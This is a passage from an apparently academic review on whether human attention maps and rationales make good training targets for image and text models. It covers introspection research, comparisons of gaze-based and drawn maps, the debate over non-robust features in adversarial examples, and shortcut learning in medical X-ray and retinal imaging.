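Marking a rationale is a way of giving reasons, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

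In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs and then named examples of categories such as detergents. They were more likely to name the brand Tide, for example, if they had learned the pair "ocean–moon". Across eight such cues, the share who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they gave reasons such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

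Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If annotators do the same, they may highlight the words that ought to make a review negative, whether or not those words influenced them. Their rationales would then show what people find plausible rather than how the annotators reached the label.

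Later critics have questioned what the stocking experiment shows. *Stranger than Fiction* points out that the position of the last pair may have made it look brighter or feel softer. A shopper who said she chose the brightest pair would then have given her real reason, even though the pair was no brighter than the others. Other shoppers may have thought the researchers wanted them to justify their choice rather than explain what caused it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the experiment misidentify what introspection is about. The possible confusion between justifying and explaining matters especially for rationales, because annotators usually have to justify a label.

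*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that people can report some of their reasons accurately. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Other people saw the same choices and could earn a bonus for working out the weights, but their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore seem to have known something about their choices that an observer could not infer.

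These results conflict with Nisbett and Wilson's less than they may seem to. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and gave them a list of attributes, all of them sensible reasons. Recognising a windmill is faster and involves no such list. Few people would consider position a reason to prefer a pair of stockings. Rationales are therefore probably more reliable for deliberate judgements than for visual recognition, and probably leave out influences that people do not consider good reasons.

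### The same people, measured three ways

If human attention maps recorded the evidence people use, different ways of making them should give similar results. Müller and colleagues tested this with 25 people and 60 pictures. Participants first sorted the pictures into six categories while an eye tracker recorded their spontaneous gaze. They then sorted them again while deliberately looking at the areas most relevant to their decision. The third time, they outlined the relevant area with a mouse.

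The researchers combined the participants' data into one map per picture for each task. They also used a convolutional network to make a Grad-CAM map for each picture. In each map, they kept the 5% of the picture with the highest values, then measured how much of this area two maps shared. Two areas chosen at random would overlap by 0.05 on average.

| Maps compared | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
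|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze and deliberate looking | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Spontaneous gaze and drawing | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Deliberate looking and drawing | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Network and spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Network and deliberate looking | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Network and drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Across all the pictures, the two gaze maps overlapped by 0.55, but spontaneous gaze and drawing overlapped by only 0.37. Each method has its own errors. People looked at boats near a lighthouse and at the centre of a landscape even when there was nothing informative there. When drawing, some people outlined all the sand in a desert, while others outlined only a small patch. Participants always did the tasks in the same order, so familiarity with the pictures may have affected the later maps.

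The method can also change the conclusion about a model. When Müller and colleagues compared only the top 5% of the maps, the network matched the drawings better than it matched the gaze maps for lighthouses and windmills, but its overlap with the drawings was close to chance for deserts and wheat fields. When they correlated the whole maps, the network matched the drawings best for every type of picture, including landscapes (0.55, against about 0.3 for gaze). They recommend manual selection when the relevant area is obvious and eye tracking when it is not, because people's drawings then become more arbitrary.

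### Whose attention should be the target?

Experts look at different areas even when they do the same task with the same equipment. In the chest X-ray study by Kittisut and colleagues, the areas that two readers viewed overlapped by only 0.41. Developers usually average the experts' gaze data, which reduces the effect of one person's distractions or of errors in the eye tracker. Averaging makes sense if all the experts are doing roughly the same thing and differ only by chance.

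Averaging experts' attention maps can be misleading when the experts use different evidence. Suppose an X-ray shows signs of a disease in two places, and either is enough for the diagnosis. One radiologist looks only at the first and another only at the second, so the average map gives each place half the attention. With the Kullback-Leibler loss that Pani and Yang use, a model that copies either radiologist exactly has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A model that divides its attention equally between the two places has a loss of 0, even though neither radiologist did this.

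An alternative is to compare the model with each expert separately and count only the closest match. The model could then follow either radiologist without penalty, even one who was looking in the wrong place. Using only the most accurate expert has a different drawback, because someone who recognises a disease at a glance may make few fixations, and the resulting map may contain less information than a slower reader's.

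Averaging experts' attention maps also hides their disagreement, which can be useful. If experts look at different regions and reach the same diagnosis, the image may contain several signs that are each enough for that diagnosis. If their diagnoses differ too, the case may be ambiguous, and a model should perhaps be less confident about it. Keeping each expert's map with that expert's diagnosis would preserve this distinction. Even a single expert's heatmap loses the order of the fixations, so it cannot show whether the expert looked at a region during an early search or a final check.

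### What an imperfect target can still add

Human attention maps can be useful for training even if they don't show how people decide. Even incomplete highlights add to a film review's negative label by marking which of its several hundred words are likely to matter. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested how much this helps by training BERT to classify film reviews with and without an explanation loss that directed its attention weights towards the words people had highlighted.

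| Reviews used for training | Labels only | Labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% |

Training on 600 reviews with labels and highlights gave about the same accuracy as training on 1,200 reviews with labels alone. Highlighting a review would therefore be worthwhile here if it took less time than labelling another one. The model saw no highlights during the test, so they could not reveal the answers.

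This makes the result stronger evidence than a related result from Carton and colleagues. In four of their six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate on the marked words alone than on the full text, with or without retraining. But people had marked the test examples too, and the number of marked words can reveal the label. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators marked nearly 40% of the words when it did and 16% when the relationship was neutral.

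Pruthi and colleagues also removed some of the human highlights at random. The more they removed, the less accurate the model tended to be (a correlation of −0.72), which suggests that the highlights carried useful information. But they did not compare human highlights with random ones. They tested random highlights only in a separate experiment, in which BERT learned to imitate another model's answers. With 1,000 reviews, accuracy was 90.6% with random highlights, 91.5% without highlights, and 93.9% with highlights taken from the other model's attention weights.

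To show that human attention maps add information that labels lack, a study should compare models trained on them with models trained on shuffled maps from examples that have the same label and about as many marked words or regions. It should also include models trained on extra labels that take annotators the same amount of time, and test all the models on data from a new source. Repeating this on the same pictures with maps from gaze, deliberate looking and drawing would show which method gives the most useful training target.

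Better accuracy would not show that the maps record how people decide, since a highlighted word can be good evidence for a label even if the annotator overlooked it when choosing that label. This matters if the aim is to make a model reason as people do. Researchers could test whether people rely on the marked regions by hiding them from new participants and checking whether their answers change. Das and colleagues showed that the regions people sharpened are usually enough to answer the question, but did not show that people need them.

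## Which predictive features do models use that people cannot see?

Even a perfect record of the evidence people use would leave out evidence they cannot perceive. The best-known demonstration that image classifiers use such evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial examples work because the alteration reverses a faint pattern that really does predict the label. Researchers had previously mostly regarded them as flaws in the networks or accidents of the training data.

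### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions apply to a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal is. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. The product is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature tends to point to the right answer. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still points to the right answer after the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ of small changes:

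E[min over δ in Δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ is 0. Small changes to the input can therefore make the feature indicate the wrong answer on average.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its usefulness under attack equals its original usefulness minus ε times its fragility. ε is the largest change allowed to the image, and fragility is how far the feature can move per unit of change. If ε is 0.5, a furriness score with a usefulness of 0.6 and a fragility of 0.4 still has a usefulness of 0.4 under attack, so it is robust. A faint texture with a usefulness of 0.5 and a fragility of 3 drops to −1, so it is not robust.

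Ordinary training favours features that help predict the label, even if a small change to the input can alter them. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a variance of 1 in each. Another, independent measurement averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The two are equally informative, because the class averages are two standard deviations apart in both. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its first-class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. A change of 0.2 in the second measurement then has as much effect as a change of 2 in the first, so an attacker would alter the second.

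Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, reduces this weakness. In the simple case, it makes the classifier behave as if a measurement with variance *v* had the larger variance

*v*/2 + *c* + √(*cv* + *v*²/4),

where *c* grows with the size of the changes allowed. If *c* is 0.1, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier is now harder to fool, but its accuracy on unaltered data falls from about 92% to 86%, because it makes much less use of the second measurement.

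### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful, non-robust features by training networks on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, say of a cat, they then chose a target class, say "deer", and adjusted the pixels in 100 small steps to make the network classify the picture as a deer. They limited the total change to an amount equivalent to about 2 levels out of 255 for a typical colour value, so the picture still looked like the same cat. They labelled it "deer" and added it to a new training set.

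Finally, they trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them. The table shows its accuracy and results for a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
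| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. On a new set of test photographs for the same ten classes, the networks trained on random and fixed targets scored 55% and 44%, so the result does not depend on one test set.

With random targets, a picture of a cat could get any label, so the visible animal barely helps predict the label. With fixed targets, each picture is labelled as the next class on the list, so all cats are labelled "deer" and all deer "dog". Accuracy is lower with fixed targets, but the evidence is stronger because the visible animal now predicts the training label perfectly. A network could fit the training set by learning that cat shapes mean "deer", but it would then call ordinary cats deer and get nearly every test picture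 wrong. Instead, the network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible animals.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which should rely less on hidden patterns. A network trained on those pictures gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Without strong hidden patterns to learn from, it learned to match the visible animals to their wrong labels.

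*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) also points out a practical consequence of the experiment. Suppose an attacker alters every training picture towards the next class but leaves the labels correct. By the same logic, a network trained on those pictures should assign ordinary pictures to the previous class, such as calling cats birds, about 43.7% of the time. A person who checked every training picture and label would find nothing wrong.

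### The conclusion about explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on predictive features that people cannot see, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also criticise methods that make explanations clearer by imposing human expectations on them, because these methods hide features that the model uses. They argue that training a model to be both robust and interpretable requires human priors, meaning human assumptions about which evidence should count. This supports training on human attention, but only if the training changes what the model relies on and not just its attention map.

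The conclusion is probably too strong for attribution maps, which show only where the evidence is. A map that highlights a cat's fur can locate the evidence correctly and make sense to a person, even if the network uses a texture there that the person cannot see. The conclusion applies better to explanations meant to identify the feature itself.

### Objections from 2019

The online journal Distill published several responses to the paper, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations might have added traces of visible features. Suppose one such feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but shifting it by 0.1 towards each assigned label creates a weak correlation. A new network could learn from that correlation without using any hidden pattern.

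Goh tested this by training a simple classifier on the altered pictures using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on ordinary test pictures, well above chance, and more complex robust features might have leaked more. With fixed targets, it reached only 6.8%, below chance. This is expected, because if all cats are relabelled "dog" and all dogs "cat", a shift of 0.1 only weakens the feature's link with the wrong label. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out such leakage. The 63.3% result therefore overstates what hidden patterns can do alone, but the objection does not undermine the 43.7% result.

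Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without altering any pictures. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of the test pictures right, and had it label the 50,000 training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had mislabelled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network still got 49.7% of the test pictures right. Wallace concluded that a network's mistakes pass on information about what it has learned, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of this.

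Engstrom and colleagues replied that their own explanation was that the first network passes on useful features. For example, if the first network had learned that green backgrounds suggest frogs, it would label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network could learn the same useful association. But anyone can see a green background, so Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not, on its own, evidence of hidden features. In the original experiment, the evidence for hidden features is the small size of the alterations.

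Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. The usual method alters a picture until one network gives the target label. Nakkiran also required that ten other networks still give the correct label. The resulting pictures fooled the first network 99.3% of the time, but a newly trained network gave them the target label only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for pictures made the usual way. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of picture, using two ways of limiting the alterations.

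| How the training pictures were altered | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, usual method | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, usual method, limit on total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, usual method, limit on each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ten networks unaffected, limit on total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, ten networks unaffected, limit on each pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |

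When the alterations affected only one network, a new network learned nothing from them and relied on the visible objects. In the third row, the new network followed visible objects more often than hidden patterns, even with the usual method. Nakkiran used a different network and allowed a total change five times as large, so his figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. Still, they suggest that networks can learn hidden patterns in several settings but do not always rely on them more than on visible ones.

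Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example contains a useful feature. If some do, correcting the flaws in networks will not eliminate adversarial examples. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account. Adversarial examples often fool several networks, which makes sense if those networks have learned the same hidden patterns. Nakkiran's pictures fooled only one network, and a new network trained on them learned nothing from them.

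In another example, Nakkiran showed that networks can be fragile even when the data contain no hidden pattern. He generated pictures that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and mislabeled 10% of them. A simple classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost half the range between them. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change about a ninetieth as large.

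Both critics also objected to the formal definition. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Goh showed how to construct a non-robust feature that reveals nothing new. Suppose someone adds the colour of the sky, which is useful and robust, to random static, which is useless and fragile. The sum still predicts the label because of the sky, but a small change to the static can reverse the prediction. The sum therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although people can see its only useful part.

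Engstrom and colleagues accepted this criticism but replied that such mixtures could not explain the fixed-target result. With such a mixture, the alterations would change only the static, so a new network would learn to link the sky to the wrong label and fail the test. The evidence for hidden features therefore comes from the experiment, and the definition alone does not identify them.

### Are the hidden patterns parts of visible ones?

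*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many of the patterns models use and people cannot see are small details of visible objects, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than patterns unrelated to those objects. These details normally appear with the animal, but they look like noise when an attacker adds them to another picture.

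To test this, they trained networks on altered pictures with random or fixed targets, so that only hidden patterns should help the networks predict ordinary labels. They then built test pictures meant to contain only robust features, adjusting an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as an original test picture. If hidden patterns were separate from visible ones, the networks should have done no better than guessing on these new pictures.

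On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, the random-target network scored 21% to 23% and the fixed-target network scored 11% to 14% across different strengths of adversarial training. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, where guessing would give 11%, the fixed-target network scored 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues regard the fixed-target scores as a lower bound, because visible features push that network towards wrong answers. The fixed-target scores on CIFAR-10 are only slightly above chance, but those on ImageNet give clearer support.

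If they are right, some of the features that people cannot see lie inside the regions that people mark. An explanation loss that directs a network to a dog's face would still let it use the texture of the nose, and its map would look just like a person's.

A newer result suggests that the test pictures may still have contained hidden patterns, which complicates this interpretation. Ilyas and colleagues used the same procedure to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training pictures. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt pictures classified 48.2% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the originals, which suggested that the procedure had removed many non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with stronger attacks. A network trained on rebuilt pictures then classified only 2.0% correctly,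 compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, and most of the successful attacks seemed to use non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, which would fit the idea of entanglement. If so, it may be impossible to make a test picture with only robust features this way.

### Do hidden patterns help with other kinds of training?

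*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training, not just training on labels. The researchers made one version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust features and another meant to contain only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version to predict labels, match two altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove added noise. The last three tasks need no labels, so the researchers then trained a simple classifier on what those networks had learned.

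Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieved on ordinary pictures. In the worst of the four cases, robust features kept 79% of the usual accuracy and non-robust features only 31%. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

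This is good evidence that hidden patterns are less general than visible ones, but weaker evidence that they are not real. Training a network to fill in missing patches favours getting the main shapes and colours right, and does little to make it learn a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting a label. The pattern could still predict the label correctly in new photographs, as it did in the relabelling experiment. Calling it a shortcut, like the hospital marks on X-rays, would require evidence that it stops working where people will use the model.

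### Separating useful patterns from flaws

The 2019 discussion ended with agreement that some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns and others exploit flaws in one network. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. For each attacked network, they trained four more from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. They measured how much this average changed between the original and altered pictures, then divided that change by the usual difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if the picture had changed class, which suggests a shared pattern, while a score near 0 suggests a flaw in the attacked network.

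The mix depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel. The table covers successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and counts scores below 0.10 as probable flaws.

| Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Attacked pictures still classified correctly | Successful attacks that were probable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
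| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks mostly exploited flaws, but the stronger ones almost always changed something that the other networks used too. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. When they used alterations designed not to affect the other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance or below. These results support both Nakkiran's finding and the original one.

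A second test produced a similar split. The researchers applied small rotations, crops and colour changes like those they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time, while 86% of those that affected only one network returned to the correct label.

The score might reflect a weakness that the five networks share, rather than a pattern in the data, because they all had the same architecture and training. The cut-off of 0.10 is also somewhat arbitrary, since Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of example to lie on a continuum. But the repeated relabelling experiment does not depend on the cut-off, and it is the best evidence here that hidden patterns help to classify new pictures.

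### Race from X-rays and sex from retinal photographs

Medical images provide evidence that does not depend on adversarial attacks. If the label comes from a patient's records, researchers can check a network's answer even when no doctor can find it in the image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can identify a patient's recorded race from chest X-rays and other scans. A later paper, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, calls the accuracy astonishing and notes that nobody had known the scans contained this information.

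A radiologist's gaze could not guide a network to a cue the radiologist does not know about. It also could not reliably show that a network trained to detect disease was using that cue. For example, if a disease were more common in one racial group in the training data, the network could use race as a shortcut while its map highlighted the lungs.

Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. But in 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million images that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had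 yet replicated the result.

Later studies confirmed that networks can predict sex from retinal photographs, though not always as well. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from another source. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used images from a varied group of eye patients. The AUC was 0.80 for photographs and 0.90 for three-dimensional scans of the retina.

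Korot and colleagues' model was less accurate on photographs from other sources, which suggests that part of what it had learned was specific to its training data, such as the camera used or the kind of people in the study. But it kept much of its accuracy, so it had also learned something that holds more widely.

Researchers have since identified some possible cues. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that predicted sex in young adults, with an AUC of 0.78, from measurements such as colour, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the paths of blood vessels. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities, a more oval disc, and one artery closer to the fovea, the spot that gives the sharpest vision. People can see an oval disc or measure an artery's position once they know to look, so at least part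 of the signal was visible but had gone unnoticed. The signal may be spread over several small differences that are hard to combine by eye.

These cues may also be robust as Ilyas and colleagues define the term, since their definition concerns whether a tiny change can reverse a feature, not whether people notice it. The shape of the optic disc might survive any change too small to see, yet an ophthalmologist who has never compared men's discs with women's might not recognize it as a cue to sex.

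Attribution maps are of limited help in finding such cues. The review reports that the fovea was important to Korot and colleagues' model, while Munk and colleagues' model relied on the optic disc. Both are prominent parts of the retina that ophthalmologists normally examine, so either map could look sensible to them, but neither would show which property of the region differs between men and women. To find that property, researchers would have to measure candidate properties, or change one at a time and check whether the model's answer changes.

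## When does it help to rule those features out?

A hidden pattern that predicts a label may reflect a stable fact about the body or a side effect of one hospital's equipment. If a developer trains a model to ignore the pattern, the model loses accuracy in the first case and avoids errors in the second. Accuracy on held-out images from the same source does not distinguish the two cases.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

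Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers have relied too much on a simple choice between signal and noise. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that some hidden patterns are not noise, because they help classify new photographs. But these patterns may still not be properties of the objects photographed. Buckner adds a third category, the artefact, which is a feature that comes partly from how a camera, a program or a network processes its input. For example, a lens flare shows a light's position and brightness, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light.

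An artefact can be reliable for one purpose and misleading for another. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is, but it misleads anyone who needs the signal's value there.

Buckner also warns against treating a feature as an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor, and some birds' plumage looks dull to people but has strong contrasts for the birds. Those contrasts may explain how the birds choose mates. They depend on the observer's eyes, as colours do for people, yet a biologist who ignored them would miss something real. This makes it hard to separate real properties from artefacts.

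Buckner connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined before *t* is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds will be blue after *t*. Goodman asked why people may project "green" onto new cases but not "grue", and concluded that the only reason was that "green" is established in their practices. W. V. Quine replied that "green" became established because evolution had shaped people to notice properties that were useful to their ancestors.

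Quine's reply gives people some reason to trust the features they notice, but, as Buckner points out, it does not show that other features will fail. Evolution did not prepare anyone to predict how proteins fold, and neural networks do that better than the formulas scientists devised. Evolution did not prepare anyone to read chest X-rays either. A white patch in the lung and a faint texture from the scanner may both predict the disease in every training image, and only images from elsewhere can show which one still does.

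Buckner suggests three ways to identify artefacts. Researchers can find out which design choices in a network produce which features, check whether very different methods detect the same feature, and test whether changing the feature changes anything else. His own migraines illustrate the third test. He used to get a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a certain German forest on a sunny day. The migraine perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, but treating it with medicine would not have changed the forest.

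This last test is too strict for diagnosis. A rash is good evidence of measles, even though hiding the rash does not cure the disease. Buckner himself allows that some sciences may need only a pattern that holds across many situations. Agreement between methods also has a limit, because every network trained on the same X-rays may learn the same flaw in how a hospital collected them. In medical imaging, the more useful check is to change the source of the data.

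### Models that recognised the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. A network could then get every label right by recognising the collection. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, investigated this by training networks in the same way as the published models. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, reports that the networks did well on held-out images from the original collections but that their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere.

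The networks' saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but text markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm in others. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that this showed the networks' performance depended on the markers. The architecture made little difference, while changes to the data had a large effect.

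A text marker is an easily visible shortcut, unlike the hidden features in adversarial examples. Human attention maps could help to remove it, since radiologists have little reason to use a letter in the corner as evidence of infection. But the researchers also trained networks on a second dataset from a single region, which they expected to contain fewer such differences, and those networks also did badly on data from elsewhere. Removing the obvious markers may therefore leave other shortcuts in place.

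DeGrave gives patient age as an example of a harder cue to classify. A model might judge from an X-ray that a patient is old and raise its estimate of infection, because the disease is more common in older people. This cue can improve predictions where that pattern holds, but a doctor would expect the model to rely on signs of disease in the image. It is also misleading at a hospital where the infected patients are mostly young.

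### The break-even point

An example shows when it helps to restrict a model to evidence people can see. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease. A visible sign agrees with the diagnosis for 85% of patients, and a hidden sign agrees for 95%. Each sign is equally reliable for sick and healthy patients. The signs are independent given the diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, an error in one sign doesn't change the chance of an error in the other.

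Out of 10,000 patients, the two signs disagree for 1,850. The hidden sign is right for 1,425 of these and the visible sign for 425, so the most accurate rule is to follow the hidden sign whenever they disagree. This rule gives the same answers as always following the hidden sign, so a model that can use both signs scores 95%. A model restricted to the visible sign scores 85%, so the restriction lowers accuracy by 10 points at this hospital.

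At a new hospital, the hidden sign agrees with the diagnosis for a proportion *r* of patients, while the visible sign still agrees for 85%. The free model still follows the hidden sign, so its accuracy is *r*. The restriction helps only if *r* is below 85%. If *r* is 90%, the hidden sign has become less reliable, but ignoring it still lowers accuracy by 5 points. If *r* is 60%, the restricted model is 25 points more accurate.

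Developers often do not know where people will use a model. Suppose a share *q* of future patients attend hospitals where *r* is 60%, and the rest attend hospitals like the first. The free model then averages 95 − 35*q* per cent, which is below 85% when *q* is more than about 29%. A developer who expects nearly all patients to come from hospitals like the first should keep the hidden sign, unless errors at the other hospitals would be much more serious.

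The example assumes that the visible sign is equally reliable everywhere, which may not be true. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested a related assumption on 16 prediction tasks, using tabular data on health, employment, education and similar subjects. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome. Models restricted to these features were less accurate than models that used all the features, both on data like the training data and on data from other settings. The restricted models also lost at least as much accuracy when the setting changed.

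*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some of the selected features were unstable, and that the unrestricted models benefited from features that were stable but not causal. This explains the result, but choosing features because they make sense to an expert still does not guarantee that they will be stable. The data were also tables with named columns, so the result may not carry over to images, where a network can find many more shortcuts.

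A less accurate model can be the better choice. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a chest X-ray model with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. At its fixed threshold, it detected only about half of the infected patients. Its performance is modest compared with the near-perfect scores of many earlier models, but a hospital could expect it to perform similarly on its own patients.

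### What a map of locations cannot control

In the example, the restricted model uses only the visible sign. Training on human attention maps does not impose that restriction, because a map marks locations and both signs can be in the same location. Suppose the visible sign is a white patch in the lower lung and the hidden sign is a fine texture in the same spot. The explanation loss can be the same whichever sign the model uses, so the ordinary classification loss will favour the texture, which predicts the training labels better.

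The resulting model has a correct map, but its accuracy falls from 95% at the first hospital to *r* at the next. The restriction neither reduces accuracy nor protects against this drop. An explanation loss can make a difference when the hidden sign lies outside the region that people look at. It then helps if the sign is unreliable elsewhere and does harm if the sign is reliable.

*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers automatically cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs, which removed most of the dates, letters and arrows near the edges. They then trained networks to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. When the training and test images came from the same mixture of six collections, the best network had an AUC of 0.997. The researchers found this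 suspicious because expert radiologists have difficulty diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays alone.

They next trained a network on COVID-19 images from a German collection and pneumonia images from an American one. Its AUC was 1.00 on only 30 held-out images from those collections and 0.38 on images from other collections. That is worse than guessing, so what the network had learned tended to mislead it on the new images. They trained a second network on two collections from the same regional health system in Spain, both processed in the same way by one team. Its AUC was 0.96 on those sources and 0.63 on new ones. This network may have learned something about the disease, but most of its success still seems to have depended on the source.

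Cropping is stricter than an explanation loss in one respect, because a network cannot use anything outside the crop. The networks still used shortcuts, perhaps signs of the patient's age or traces of image processing. The crop box included some tissue outside the lungs, so a tighter outline might have removed a few more shortcuts.

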